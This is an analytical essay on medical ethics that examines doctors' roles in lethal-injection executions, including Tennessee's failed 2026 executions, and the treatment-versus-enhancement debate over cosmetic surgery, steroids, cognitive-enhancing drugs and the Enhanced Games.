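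Prison doctors may find it particularly hard to stay out of executions. Green Neal was in the execution chamber when South Carolina killed eight prisoners he had a duty to treat. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, he broke 37 years of silence in 2022, telling a newspaper, "I'm supposed to be saving people, not killing people."

### Courts, medical boards and certification

The best-known refusal came in California in February 2006, when the state was about to execute Michael Morales. Judge Jeremy Fogel worried that prisoners in earlier executions might have been conscious after receiving the paralyzing drug. He gave the state a choice between using only an anesthetic and bringing in an expert to make sure Morales was unconscious. California chose the expert and found two anesthesiologists willing to attend.

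An appeals court then said that the anesthesiologists would have to step in if Morales woke up or seemed to be in pain. They withdrew hours before the scheduled execution, saying that intervening would be unethical. The state turned to Fogel's other option but could not find a licensed professional to inject the anesthetic before the death warrant expired. That December, Fogel ruled that California's procedure, as carried out, was unconstitutional.

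The court had tried to protect Morales by giving the two anesthesiologists a larger role, and they withdrew because of it. A doctor who puts a waking prisoner back under spares him pain but also allows the execution to continue. California has not executed anyone since January 2006. The anesthesiologists' withdrawal is only part of the reason, since years of litigation followed and Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium in 2019.

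The North Carolina Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, announced in January 2007 that it might discipline any doctor who did more than attend an execution. State law required a doctor to be there, and the prison's procedure also called for the doctor to monitor the prisoner. The Department of Correction sued, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled four to three in its favor, holding that the board could not punish doctors for doing what the legislature had required. In effect, the court let the legislature define this part of a doctor's job, much as Veatch thinks a society may.

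In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology warned that it could revoke the certification of any anesthesiologist who took part in an execution, a penalty that did not depend on state law. Doctors can practice without certification, but many hospitals require it, so losing it could end an anesthesiologist's career. The threat applied only to anesthesiologists, the doctors best trained for the task, so a state could still recruit an emergency doctor or a surgeon.

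The profession's refusal also gave states an argument in court against requiring more safeguards for prisoners. When the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's lethal injection procedure in 2008, Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately about the ethics rules that keep doctors, nurses and paramedics away from executions. He reasoned that a prisoner could not demand a safeguard that these rules forbid them to provide.

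### Secrecy, substitutes and other methods

The Missouri judge had asked for an anesthesiologist after hearing anonymous testimony from the surgeon then in charge of the state's lethal injections. The surgeon admitted that he was dyslexic, sometimes mixed up numbers and had varied the amount of anesthetic. A newspaper later identified him as Alan Doerhoff and reported that patients had repeatedly sued him for malpractice. In 2007 Missouri passed a law that let members of an execution team sue anyone who revealed their identity, and barred licensing boards from disciplining them for taking part. An appeals court also lifted the requirement for an anesthesiologist.

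Other states have protected participants in similar ways. Some laws declare that helping with an execution is not the practice of medicine, which puts it outside a medical board's authority. In 2013, Georgia made the identities of participants and drug suppliers a "confidential state secret". The law professor Ty Alper wrote in 2009 that he knew of no doctor whom a board had disciplined for taking part in an execution.

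Secrecy can protect doctors from harassment, but it also hides whether they are competent. *Reality v. Illusion* (2026) argues that the public has a constitutional right to information about the entire execution process, partly because people cannot otherwise judge whether it is decent. In JURIST's *‘Lethal Injection is Based on the Illusion of Science’* (2026), the law professor Corinna Barrett Lain describes extensive measures states use to hide botched executions.

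States have also replaced doctors with other staff. North Carolina changed its law in 2015 so that a nurse, a physician assistant or a paramedic could monitor the prisoner. Nurses and paramedics also have professional rules against taking part, so the change moved the ethical problem to people with less training and often less power to refuse an employer.

States can avoid the need to find a vein by changing the method of execution. Alabama's teams failed to get intravenous lines into two prisoners in 2022, and the state executed one of them, Kenneth Smith, in January 2024 with nitrogen gas delivered through a mask. Witnesses saw Smith shake and writhe for several minutes, so a method that needs less medical skill is not necessarily gentler. Idaho called off Thomas Creech's execution in 2024 after failing for nearly an hour to place a line, and the next year it passed a law making the firing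 squad its main method.

Doctors have also had some part in this change. The Marshall Project (2025) profiled James Williams, an emergency doctor in Texas who has become a leading expert witness on the firing squad, testifying for prisoners who want an alternative to lethal injection. The AMA's opinion counts technical advice about executions as participation, and the testimony it expressly permits concerns trials, sentencing and competence. Read literally, the opinion might forbid a doctor to help a prisoner argue for a less painful death.

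### Tennessee in 2026

Tennessee kept lethal injection and kept a doctor on hand, but it adopted a new procedure in January 2025. At monthly rehearsals, the execution team used to place a real IV line in a volunteer. The new procedure dropped that step, according to the Nashville Scene.

In August 2025, a warden accidentally revealed the name of the state's execution doctor, Mark Fowler, at the execution of Byron Black. According to AusDoc's *Doctors in the death chamber*, Fowler was a friend of the previous execution doctor, who had invited him to an execution in 2018 so that he might take over later. Fowler testified in October 2025 that he had not placed a central line since he stopped working in an emergency room about twelve years earlier. He also said he had not known that placing one could be part of his job, NPR reported.

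On May 21, 2026, Tennessee tried to execute Tony Carruthers, who was on death row for three murders and maintains his innocence. The team quickly placed one intravenous line but could not place the backup that the procedure requires. After attempts on Carruthers's arm, hand and foot, Fowler tried to put in a central line and failed. When a lawyer for Carruthers questioned Fowler's qualifications, Fowler replied, "I am qualified," NewsChannel 5 reported. The attempts lasted more than an hour, until Governor Bill Lee ordered the warden to stop. Fowler later claimed that he had called off the execution himself because he did not have enough anesthetic, according to TMZ's *Doctor Who Botched Christa Pike's Execution Claims He's 'Not Incompetent'* (2026).

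Carruthers's sister, Tonya Hervey, filed a complaint against Fowler with the state's Department of Health in July. ABC News' *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics* (2026) sets out her grounds:

- he violated medical ethics by participating in an execution;
- he injected a local anesthetic without establishing that Carruthers was not allergic to it;
- he kept searching for a vein despite Carruthers's visible agony;
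- he was not qualified to place a central line.

The family also believes Carruthers had a stroke that left him partly paralyzed. Ervin Yen, a retired cardiac anesthesiologist who has witnessed many executions, thought the attempts were very unlikely to have caused a stroke. He added that a doctor who hasn't placed a central line in years is not necessarily unqualified. The claim about the allergy is also open to question, because one of Carruthers's own lawyers has written that the doctor asked about it first.

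Hervey's first ground depends on the profession's view of what doctors are for, and it would probably fail if Tennessee's authorities reasoned as North Carolina's court did. Her other grounds concern how Fowler treated Carruthers. A board could consider those even if it thought it acceptable for doctors to help with executions, just as it could discipline a surgeon for carelessness without objecting to surgery.

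That same month, more than 40 doctors and nurses wrote to Lee asking him to pause executions and remove health workers from the procedure. They argued that a state that needs medical staff for executions will get people "willing to set aside their professional ethics", and that what happened to Carruthers was a predictable result. Nine Republican state senators who support the death penalty had already asked for an independent review. Lee answered in July that executions would go ahead without changes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

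The state would not say whether it would use the same doctor again. It executed Anthony Darrell Hines on August 13, and Fowler told NBC News that he had declared the time of death. The next prisoner due for execution was Christa Pike, who was eighteen when she took part in the murder of a classmate. Her lawyers warned that her veins were small and compromised. They asked the courts to order hanging instead, or to allow lethal injection only if a qualified doctor who had placed a central line "this decade" inserted hers. The AMA forbids any doctor to do this for an execution.

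Six days before Pike's execution date, Fowler told NPR that the doctor does not take part in executions and only declares the person dead. By the AMA's standard, declaring death would itself be participation. On September 30, he again did more than that. In his account, reported in Fox News' *Christa Pike’s execution doctor says misplaced IV sent lethal drugs* (2026), a misplaced IV line sent the drug into the tissue of Pike's arms instead of her bloodstream. When the team called him into the chamber after about 45 minutes, she was alive and gasping for air. He thought the drug might be working slowly and decided to give it more time.

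Pike survived two injections and went to a hospital, where doctors worked to save her life. She had regained consciousness by October 6. Lee, who had refused all summer to pause executions, halted them for the rest of the year, as Daniel Miller (2026) reported in *Christa Pike survives execution attempt in Tennessee as governor halts executions*. A judge ordered the state to preserve the evidence, and a state representative asked Lee to remove the doctor, according to WIVK's *Tennessee Lawmaker Calls for Firing Doctor After Christa Pike Execution Failure* (2026).

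Fowler has since acknowledged that the team should have stopped when Pike complained of severe pain in her arm. He also told an interviewer that he was not incompetent or ashamed of his work, and he dismissed Carruthers's moans as "a bit of theater". These remarks matter for the argument that doctors should attend executions to spare prisoners pain, because a doctor can do that only by taking a prisoner's complaints as seriously as a patient's. In both executions, the team carried on after the prisoner complained.

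The outcome of Hervey's complaint is not public. Tennessee's Health Department keeps complaints confidential until it brings formal charges, and will not confirm whether an investigation exists.

### What the refusal achieved and who paid for it

Doctors' refusals have not stopped lethal injection, which remains the main method of execution nationwide. NPR counts 170 executions in 17 states since the start of 2020. Refusals helped halt executions in California and North Carolina, although other lawsuits contributed in both states. North Carolina has executed nobody since 2006. Missouri resumed executions once the courts no longer required an anesthesiologist.

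The main weakness of doctors' refusal is that a state needs only one who is willing. Almost every doctor in Tennessee could have refused and the state would still have had Fowler, who came to the job through a friend. Drug companies have had more leverage because only a few of them make the drugs. Governors have cited the companies' refusal to sell as one reason for halting executions, and it has pushed other states toward gas and the firing squad.

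The refusal probably also affects which doctors take part. If anesthesiologists risk their certification and respected colleagues condemn the work, those who still take part are likely to be less skilled, less concerned about professional opinion, or both. The Tennessee letter blamed the state for relying on such people, but the profession's ban helps explain why the state had so few others to choose from. It is hard to say how much difference a better doctor would have made, because secrecy laws prevent a proper comparison and a doctor's presence has not guaranteed success elsewhere. When Oklahoma executed Clayton Lockett in 2014, a doctor placed the intravenous line, the drugs leaked into the surrounding tissue, and Lockett took 43 minutes to die.

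Prisoners have suffered most of the physical harm, first from untrained or unpracticed people searching for a vein and then from methods that states adopted to avoid needing one. Victims' families have waited through the delays. The doctors who refused have suffered very little. They can reply that the state causes the harm and could prevent it by not executing people, though a doctor who supports the death penalty cannot easily make that argument.

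The Tennessee health workers avoided part of this difficulty by asking for a pause in executions as well as the removal of medical staff. If Lee had granted only the second request, Pike would still have faced a lethal injection, with nobody in the room trained to notice that the drug was going into her arms.

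## Cosmetic surgery and performance-enhancing drugs

Most of the objections to doctors helping with executions do not apply to a facelift or a course of steroids. The patient wants the result and expects to survive, no state has forced the request on them, and the procedure can succeed without anyone dying. The remaining objection is that medicine exists to deal with disease and injury, and someone who only wants to look better or run faster has neither.

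Doctors have applied that claim unevenly. Many surgeons openly make their living from cosmetic operations, while a doctor who supplies testosterone to a healthy cyclist can lose the right to practice. Medicine's purposes would explain this difference only if cosmetic surgery served one of them and giving steroids to healthy athletes served none.

### Treatment and enhancement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* includes cosmetic surgery, growth hormone to make people taller, and steroids to make athletes stronger among its standard examples of enhancement. The philosopher Norman Daniels offers the best-known way of separating enhancement from treatment, which is that treatment brings people back toward normal functioning while enhancement takes them beyond it. As Raphael explains in *The ethics of cosmetic enhancement* (2010), Daniels thinks health care should keep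 people as close as possible to normal functioning so that they have a fair share of the opportunities their society offers.

Short stature is a hard case for this view. Daniels discusses two boys who will grow up to be about 160 centimeters tall. One has a growth hormone deficiency caused by a brain tumor, and the other makes plenty of the hormone but has short parents. Other people will treat both as short men, and injections might help both, but on Daniels's account only the first boy has a disease. The US Food and Drug Administration departed from this distinction in 2003, when it approved growth hormone for very short children even when doctors can find no cause, which in effect made height itself a reason to prescribe.

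Raphael, a doctor, points out that tall and good-looking people earn more and find desirable partners more easily. If opportunity is what matters, one could argue that short or plain people are functionally impaired too. Daniels can reply that people are entitled to normal functioning through health care, but not to equal chances in every competition. This preserves his distinction, but it also means the second boy gets no help with a disadvantage as large as the first boy's.

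Breast reconstruction after cancer complicates the distinction between reconstructive and cosmetic surgery. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons calls surgery reconstructive if it works on abnormal structures and cosmetic if it works on normal ones. It says insurers seldom pay for cosmetic surgery because it is elective. Raphael replies that reconstruction after a mastectomy is also elective, since the patient chooses it and doesn't need it to survive. The distinction between normal and abnormal structures works better, but it too has an exception. Since 1998, American insurers that cover mastectomies have also had to cover surgery on the other breast to make the two match. That breast is healthy, and the surgery on it is for appearance.

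Vaccination poses the opposite problem because it takes children beyond normal functioning, yet nobody concludes that pediatricians should stop providing it. A vaccinated child can resist measles in a way that a normal, healthy, unvaccinated child cannot.

Reconstruction and vaccination suggest that a doctor should focus more on how an act is connected to disease than on whether it leaves the body normal or better than normal. Vaccination prevents a disease, and matching the second breast repairs part of what a disease did. This version of the distinction covers both cases but still excludes a facelift. It does not help with the second boy, unless being very short counts as a disease.

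Public insurance in the Netherlands once paid for cosmetic procedures if the patient met set criteria. Raphael lists three of them: a woman's nipples were level with her elbows or lower, her upper and lower body differed by more than four dress sizes, or the patient looked at least ten years older than their age. The criteria look arbitrary, but they show how far from typical someone's appearance had to be before the Dutch system treated it as a medical matter.

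### The man who asks to be blinded

A patient's informed consent and willingness to pay don't always justify an operation, so letting patients decide doesn't avoid the debate about what counts as disease. In the case of the modern Oedipus who wants a doctor to blind him, Miller and Brody object that doing so would contravene medicine's goals, harm him with no compensating medical benefit, and pass off mutilation as medical practice. These objections apply even if he consents.

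*Physician-Patient Relationship in Current Cosmetic Surgery Demands More than Mere Respect* describes a novelist who is writing about a man without legs and wants a surgeon to amputate his own legs so that he will know how his character feels. The amputation would benefit him by his own standards, since it might improve the book, but the benefit isn't medical and he would be disabled for life. Anyone who thinks the surgeon should refuse accepts that a sincere, informed request is not enough to make an operation medicine.

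Both examples combine the lack of a medical purpose with a terrible injury, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes refusal seem right. A surgeon who pierces a healthy patient's ears also serves no medical purpose, but hardly anyone objects. The Oedipus case shows that consent does not turn an act into medicine, but not that doctors must refuse every act that isn't medicine.

Real requests for amputation are also harder to judge than invented ones. In the late 1990s Robert Smith, a surgeon in Scotland, removed a healthy leg from each of two men who had felt for years that the limb was not part of them. He believed that only surgery would relieve their distress. His hospital stopped him from performing a third amputation. Unlike Oedipus, these patients had a persistent condition that psychiatrists now recognize as a disorder, so Smith could say that he was treating it. Whether he was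 right is an ordinary medical matter that depends on whether amputation works and whether anything less drastic would. Diagnosis has changed the argument about cosmetic surgery in the same way.

### Miller, Brody and Chung on cosmetic surgery

In *Cosmetic Surgery and the Internal Morality of Medicine* (2000), Miller, Brody and the plastic surgeon Kevin Chung reported that American surgeons performed the four most common cosmetic operations 443,728 times in 1997, 150 percent more than in 1992. They saw a financial reason for the growth. Managed care was cutting into doctors' income and autonomy, but surgeons could sell cosmetic surgery directly to patients because insurers did not cover it.

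Cosmetic procedures have become much more common since then. The American total, including injections and other nonsurgical procedures, rose from over 1.6 million in 1997 to nearly 13 million in 2015, according to the Effingham Herald's *Does God want you to have a nose job*. For 2024, the International Society of Aesthetic Plastic Surgery estimated about 17.4 million cosmetic operations and 20.5 million nonsurgical procedures worldwide. Eyelid surgery was the most common operation.

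Miller, Brody and Chung accept reconstructive surgery for disease, injury and gross physical abnormality as a core medical practice. They see purely cosmetic surgery as different because the patient has no malady, meaning no disease, injury or comparable condition. A patient may be miserable about a nose that is within the normal range, but Miller, Brody and Chung deny that doctors have to "relieve any and all pain and suffering". Raphael adds that even psychiatrists, who come closest to treating the disappointments of ordinary life, set limits, for instance on how late a patient may call.

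The last part of the argument is the duty not to cause disproportionate harm. Every operation carries risks, and when there is no malady to treat, no medical benefit offsets them. Brody and Miller extended this reasoning to enhancement in general in 2005, and American Medical News (2006) quoted Brody's view that enhancement challenges the integrity of the profession. The same article gave the opposing view of Ronald Bailey, a writer who supports enhancement.

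Miller, Brody and Chung describe a continuum from reconstructive to cosmetic surgery with no clear boundary. According to Raphael, they want the defect to be clearly visible, so that a surgeon isn't relying only on the patient's unhappiness. This standard allows a good deal of surgery near the reconstructive end, such as correcting a feature that anyone would notice, but it excludes patients who look normal to everyone else, however much they suffer.

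They are much harsher about how surgeons sell their services. In a passage Gaehwiler quotes in *Cosmetic Surgery*, they describe doctors as salesmen who offer free consultations, often with computer images of the expected result. The advertisements target women, play on dissatisfaction with their bodies and encourage unrealistic hopes, while leaving out risks, complications and the chance of a disappointing outcome. Surgeons also claim to improve patients' self-confidence, although Raphael notes that, unlike surgeons who operate on transgender patients, they generally do not work with mental health professionals. These criticisms rest on the duty not to misrepresent medicine, and they would apply even if cosmetic surgery served a good medical goal.

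Hennink-Kaminski (2006) analyzed 1,857 cosmetic surgery advertisements that appeared in American city magazines between 1985 and 2004. Surprisingly few mentioned risks, and financial incentives became more common over time. However, most used rational rather than emotional appeals, which fits less well with the charge that surgeons prey on insecurity. Some surgeons share the concern about advertising. In *Mary had a little lipo?*, the British Association of Aesthetic Plastic Surgeons objected to the unrestricted spread of cosmetic surgery advertising and asked for protection for children.

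If doctors have no duty to relieve suffering that does not come from a malady, a surgeon may refuse to perform cosmetic surgery, but it does not follow that the surgeon must refuse. To show that, Miller, Brody and Chung need their point about harm, which depends on counting only medical benefits. A patient who thinks years of greater confidence are worth a small surgical risk could object that this benefit should count too. The best answer is probably that doctors have no special competence to judge such benefits, whereas they can judge whether an operation will restore someone's breathing.

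Raphael raises another difficulty with Miller and Brody's view that medicine's goals evolve with society. Cosmetic surgery has become so common in some places that people there expect women to have breast implants. If enough people come to regard an unaltered body as defective, the accepted meaning of "malady" may change, and an evolutionary account might have to change with it. Miller and Brody could reply that the profession should help direct this evolution and resist changes that come from its own advertising. But they would then need a standard for telling good changes from bad ones, and they could not get it from the current state of the profession.

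Other accounts of medicine's norms give clearer answers, though not always attractive ones. Raphael thinks Pellegrino's account could support or oppose cosmetic surgery, depending on whether the patient's own idea of the good outweighs the risks of operating on healthy tissue. Veatch, as an externalist, can accept cosmetic surgery because society values the results. By the same reasoning, doctors could castrate boys to preserve their high singing voices if society prized such voices.

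Gaehwiler proposes to keep cosmetic surgery legal but stop calling it medicine. An essay published by The Hastings Center makes a similar suggestion, comparing cosmetic medicine to hairdressing, although its author would not let hairdressers operate. But if only people with medical training can do the work safely, patients will still go to clinics to see doctors for it, and will trust them as doctors. Renaming the work would do little to change that. One of Gaehwiler's readers also objected that a skin graft on a healed facial burn often only makes the face more acceptable to others, yet everyone counts it as medicine.

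Some plastic surgeons are as critical as the philosophers. Atiyeh, Rubeiz and Hayek (2008), in *Aesthetic/Cosmetic Surgery and Ethical Challenges*, complain that much of modern medicine, including their own field, now fulfills wishes when it should be healing people. Yet they do not think a surgeon can call cosmetic operations categorically right or wrong. They would have the surgeon ask whether the operation can achieve what the patient wants and whether it will make the patient happier. Buttura da Prato, Cartier and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical foundations of patient-centered care in aesthetic medicine*, also accept that their field aims to improve appearance and not to cure disease, and they propose ethical rules for practicing it. Both groups make their living from the practice they are judging, and one of Buttura da Prato's coauthors works for a pharmaceutical company.

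The growth of cosmetic work also affects patients who are ill. Raphael cites two American studies of waiting times for dermatologists. People who asked for Botox, an injection that smooths wrinkles, waited about a week on average, while those who reported a changing mole, which can be a sign of skin cancer, waited 26 to 38 days. This objection is about justice, and it would apply to any profitable service that drew doctors away from the sick. But someone who believes that medicine exists for the sick has a particular reason to find those waiting times disturbing.

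### Turning a wish into a disease

A surgeon who accepts that medicine treats disease can still defend a facelift by arguing that the patient has a disease. In *Pathologizing Ugliness*, Aquino (2022) studies how surgeons make this argument, including in their marketing. Textbooks use the term "aesthetic pathology" for features that work well but look wrong. Aquino cites Naomi Wolf's account of Arthur Balin, an American dermatologist who suggested in 1978 that doctors would benefit from regarding ugliness as a disease instead of a cosmetic problem.

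Aquino finds three kinds of claim behind the idea of aesthetic pathology:

- Ugliness does harm. Attractive people seem more honest and capable to others, and they tend to earn more. One study found that people whom others had rated more attractive at fifteen were better off at thirty-six. In the 1930s, surgeons argued that prominent ears or wrinkles could cause an "inferiority complex", which gave them a psychological condition to treat.
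- Ugliness is a dysfunction. If an attractive face helps people find partners and jobs, then a face that fails to attract performs a biological function badly. One Sydney surgeon said that the nose's aesthetic function is to enhance the eyes.
- Ugliness is a measurable deviation. Surgeons refer to standard angles and ratios, such as an angle of 115 to 130 degrees between the nose and the forehead. The American surgeon Stephen Marquardt designed a mask based on the golden ratio that practitioners can lay over a photograph to find flaws.

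The claim about measurement is the weakest. Measuring a face precisely does not establish that it is diseased. Critics of Marquardt's mask also say he relied heavily on fashion models as his standard, and that the mask fits Asian faces badly.

The claim about dysfunction is more interesting because it draws on a respectable theory. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defines disease as a part of the body performing its function less well than is typical for the species, where functions are contributions to survival and reproduction. He meant to keep values out of the definition. But Aquino argues that it can be stretched to cover a plain face, because human beings reproduce by attracting each other. A defender of Boorse might answer that faces have no typical level of attractiveness comparable to the typical output of a heart. Even so, Aquino's argument gives some reason to doubt that biology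 alone can keep cosmetic surgery out of medicine.

Aquino also describes a loop in which surgery changes the standards that justify it. Dentists in the United States have straightened and whitened so many teeth that straight white teeth now seem normal there, and ordinary teeth seem defective. What is normal can also become the ideal. Most people have ten fingers, and surgeons treat that number as ideal when they remove a harmless extra one. Once a deviation has a medical name, operating on it looks like a repair. Everyone agrees that fixing a broken jaw is reconstructive. If a "prominent" jaw is also a pathology, then reducing it is reconstructive too, and the distinction that Miller, Brody and Chung rely on disappears even though nobody has refuted it.

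Hofmann sees cosmetic surgery as part of a wider expansion of what counts as disease. His examples include protruding ears and sunken chests, which doctors classify and treat even when hearing and breathing are normal. He doubts that appeals to medicine's goals can stop this expansion. He proposes instead that relieving pain and suffering should generally come before promoting happiness, and present suffering before possible future benefits. Under this rule, the dermatologist should see the patient with the mole first, but would not have to refuse the patient who wants Botox when nobody else is waiting.

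Aquino's examples come mostly from textbooks, marketing and other scholars' fieldwork, so they show how the redescription works but not how often surgeons use it. Redescription also doesn't have to be a trick. The philosopher Francesca Minerva thinks that distress and stigma can justify treating some unattractive features as pathological. A child whose classmates torment him about his ears does suffer, but the difficulty with calling his ears pathological is that the suffering comes from his classmates.

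Another philosopher, Margaret Little, based a separate objection on that point, as Amadio explains in *Are Cosmetic Surgeons Complicit in Promoting Suspect Norms of Beauty?* (2010). Some standards of beauty are deeply tied to injustice, and Little's clearest example is surgery to make Black patients look white. A surgeon who performs such operations helps sustain the standard, even if each patient is grateful. Little's ideal surgeon doesn't promote these operations and speaks out against the pressure behind them, but occasionally performs one when nothing else will relieve a patient's real suffering.

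Amadio finds it unrealistic to expect surgeons to campaign against their own specialty. He also notes that many requests involve no unjust standard. A man who wants his ears pinned back is responding to social pressure, but not to pressure on a historically oppressed group. Little's objection therefore covers only part of cosmetic surgery. It also comes from general ethics, so it would apply equally to a company that sold skin-lightening cream.

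### Patients with body dysmorphic disorder

Some people who ask for cosmetic surgery have body dysmorphic disorder, a psychiatric condition in which a person becomes preoccupied with a flaw in their appearance that other people can barely see or cannot see at all. In a 2016 review, David Veale and colleagues estimated that it affects about 2 percent of adults in the community, 13 percent of patients in general cosmetic surgery and 20 percent of those seeking nose surgery.

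Surgery seldom helps people with body dysmorphic disorder. Atiyeh and colleagues warn that such patients have unrealistic goals and are unlikely to be happy whatever the result. In 2005 Canice Crerand and colleagues reported on 200 people with the disorder, 64 percent of whom had received surgery, skin treatment or other nonpsychiatric care for their supposed flaws. The treatment rarely improved the disorder. Surgeons often miss the diagnosis. In a 2002 survey of American aesthetic surgeons, 84 percent said they had operated on someone and realized only afterward that the patient had the disorder.

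A 2014 study suggests that refusing cosmetic surgery to everyone with body dysmorphic disorder may be too simple. A Brazilian team led by Gabriel Felix followed women with mild or moderate symptoms who had nose surgery, and found that most no longer met the criteria for the disorder a year later. The group was small, and its members had slight but real flaws, so the finding does not extend to severe cases.

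These patients are an awkward case for the argument from medicine's purposes. They have a recognized disease and suffer badly from it, so helping them is clearly a medical goal. Yet surgeons have the most reason to refuse them, because an operation usually leaves the disease untouched. A healthy person who wants a smaller nose and will be pleased with it has a weaker claim on medicine but is more likely to benefit from surgery. In practice, then, the duties to be competent and avoid harm guide a careful surgeon more than whether the patient has a malady.

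### Steroids for an athlete

Miller and Brody combine several reasons in their objection to prescribing anabolic steroids for an athlete. The table separates these reasons and shows whether each would still apply if the drug were safe, the athlete fully understood it and the sport allowed it.

| Reason for refusing | What it rests on | Would it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The prescription serves no valid medical goal | Medicine's ends | Yes |
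| Steroids are not medically indicated, so prescribing them misrepresents medicine | Medicine's ends and honesty | Only if the doctor presents them as treatment |
| Complications may far outweigh a brief athletic advantage | Harm | No |
| The athlete or others may infer from the doctor's willingness that the risks are trivial | Deception about risk | Not for this athlete |
| Giving some athletes an unfair advantage looks like proper treatment | Fairness in sport | No |

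Miller and Brody were writing about steroids as they actually were, so they did not need to consider one that was safe and permitted. For actual steroids, the reasons for refusing support each other and make a strong case. High doses can damage the heart and liver, suppress natural testosterone production and cause infertility. An athlete under pressure to win is also likely to underestimate these dangers.

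To test how much the claim about medicine's goals can support by itself, suppose a harmless pill made sprinters slightly faster and every sport had approved it. A doctor who prescribed it would not be healing anyone. But many people would find it odd to call this a violation of professional integrity, when the same doctor can prescribe contraceptives to a healthy woman without complaint. One could stretch "promoting health" to include contraception, since pregnancy carries risks, but it is more natural to say that doctors may do some useful things that are not strictly medical, provided they do them safely and honestly.

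Miller and Brody might accept that the imaginary prescription is at worst a borderline case. They would then hold that there is a presumption against acts that lack a medical goal, and that harm, deception or unfairness turns this presumption into a prohibition. This position fits what they say about cosmetic surgery better than an absolute rule against such acts would.

When an athlete already buys steroids from a website and asks a doctor to monitor his heart, monitoring him protects his health, which is a medical goal, and refusing would leave him in greater danger. Prescribing the steroids would be different, because it would make the doctor a supplier. People who defend doctors taking part in executions also argue that a doctor can make something safer that will happen anyway. That argument is much easier to accept in the athlete's case, because the doctor can look after him without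 taking part in what harms him.

### Drugs to sharpen a healthy mind

Neurologists face a similar request from students and professionals who want stimulants, or the wakefulness drug modafinil, to concentrate better. In 2009 the ethics committee of the American Academy of Neurology published guidance on adults who ask for such drugs without having a neurological disorder. Dan Larriviere and his coauthors concluded that neurologists may ethically prescribe them, subject to the usual principles of respecting autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm, but may also refuse, because nobody has a right to enhancement.

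The academy's answer is very different from Miller and Brody's. It left the decision to each neurologist's judgment about the patient and the drug, whereas every neurologist ought to refuse if prescribing without a medical goal violated professional integrity. A neurologist who declines because the evidence is poor is still refusing on professional grounds, but a colleague who has assessed a different patient may reasonably decide otherwise.

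A 2020 analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled studies of healthy adults and found small improvements from modafinil and methylphenidate, but none overall from dexamphetamine. Giving a healthy person a drug with small benefits makes sense only if the drug is very safe, so a neurologist could follow the academy's guidance and still refuse most requests.

The academy was stricter about children. In 2013 it endorsed a position paper by William Graf and colleagues, who concluded that doctors could not justify prescribing these drugs to healthy children who are too young to decide for themselves. They also advised against prescribing them to older adolescents, partly for reasons of professional integrity. The drugs and their purpose are the same at fifteen as at thirty, but the patient's ability to consent and the risk to a developing brain differ. This suggests that consent matters more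 in the academy's thinking than in Miller and Brody's.

### Anti-doping rules and the Enhanced Games

Doctors who work with athletes have little of the discretion that neurologists have. The World Anti-Doping Code, which governs most international sport, applies to doctors as "athlete support personnel". They violate it if they give an athlete a banned substance, supply one or help cover up its use. They also need an acceptable reason to possess banned substances in connection with an athlete. Bans from sport for supplying or administering a banned substance generally start at four years and can last for life. Doctors must also know the rules and cooperate with testing.

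Under the Code's therapeutic use exemption, an athlete can take a banned drug if she needs it for a diagnosed condition, if there is no reasonable permitted alternative, and if the drug is unlikely to raise her performance above what it would be in normal health. This rule expresses the distinction between treatment and enhancement, and a committee applies it to individual medical files. Daniels's critics are right that the line is blurry in places, but sports authorities have found it clear enough to use.

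A ban from sport does not stop a doctor from practicing medicine, but a medical regulator can. In 2021 a British medical tribunal found that Richard Freeman, the former doctor for British Cycling and the professional team Sky, had ordered testosterone gel knowing or believing that it was meant to improve a rider's performance. The tribunal also found that he had lied about the order, and he lost his registration.

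The organizers of the Enhanced Games tried to remove the reasons for such rules. Aron D'Souza, a businessman, founded the Games as a competition in which athletes could openly use performance-enhancing drugs. The first Games were scheduled for Las Vegas in May 2026, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting, and the organizers offered a million dollars for breaking certain world records. They planned to screen athletes before they competed, including their hearts and blood, to have doctors supervise drug use, and to allow only substances that American regulators had approved.

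In theory, this plan addresses most of the reasons in the table. Competitors would all have the same permission, which deals with fairness within the event. Open use makes deception less likely, and supervision and screening should reduce harm. If the plan worked as described, the only remaining objection to the doctors' involvement would be that they were serving no medical goal.

Drug approval and health screening were unlikely to remove the objection that the drugs harm athletes. Regulators approve a drug for particular patients at particular doses, and approval for a man with a testosterone deficiency is little evidence that the drug is safe for a healthy sprinter who combines it with several others. Screening before a race can detect existing heart problems but not damage that takes ten years to appear. Large prizes also give athletes a reason to take more than a cautious doctor would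 advise. The World Anti-Doping Agency called the project dangerous and irresponsible.

The doctors' position was awkward too, because the company behind the Games planned to sell enhancement products to the public. Atiyeh and colleagues describe a similar problem at beauty spas that hire a doctor as "medical director". The doctor is typically off site, and the title mainly allows the spa to buy drugs and equipment. Supervision protects patients only if the doctor can say no to the business. In 2025 World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, adopted a rule that lets it exclude people who take part in or support events like the Games, including swimmers and medical staff.

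### Why doctors accepted one kind of enhancement

Most doctors at first avoided cosmetic surgery because of the maxim "do no harm", as Sullivan recounts in *Advertising Cosmetic Surgery* (2010). The First World War helped to change this. Surgeons rebuilt the faces of wounded soldiers, who wanted to look right as well as to eat and breathe, and American Heritage describes the period as a rare truce between the defenders of "serious" and "frivolous" surgery. The same operations also worked on healthy civilians. Doctors could later diagnose these patients with an inferiority complex, and medical advertising brought in customers after it returned in 1982.

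Steroids had no comparable route into ordinary practice. They had legitimate uses, but sports authorities had begun to ban them by the 1970s, and in 1990 Congress put them under the same law as narcotics. A surgeon who performs a facelift answers to the patient, the medical board and perhaps a court, while a doctor who supplies an athlete with steroids also answers to officials whose job is to protect other competitors.

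Safety explains less of the difference than one might expect. Steroids are dangerous at the doses athletes use, but surgery can be dangerous too. Atiyeh and colleagues note that liposuction under general anesthesia seems to cause a disproportionate share of the deaths and serious complications in office-based surgery. If risk were decisive, doctors would treat the riskiest cosmetic operations as suspiciously as steroids.

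Fairness explains more, though people compete on looks too. Atiyeh and colleagues mention job seekers who believe they lost out to better-looking rivals, and older workers who want to look younger to compete with the young. When some have surgery, others face more pressure to do the same. But a race has rules that define cheating and officials who enforce them, while a job market has no rule against facelifts. Requests for drugs to sharpen the mind support this explanation, since offices have no doping tests and the neurologists' academy allowed its members to prescribe the drugs.

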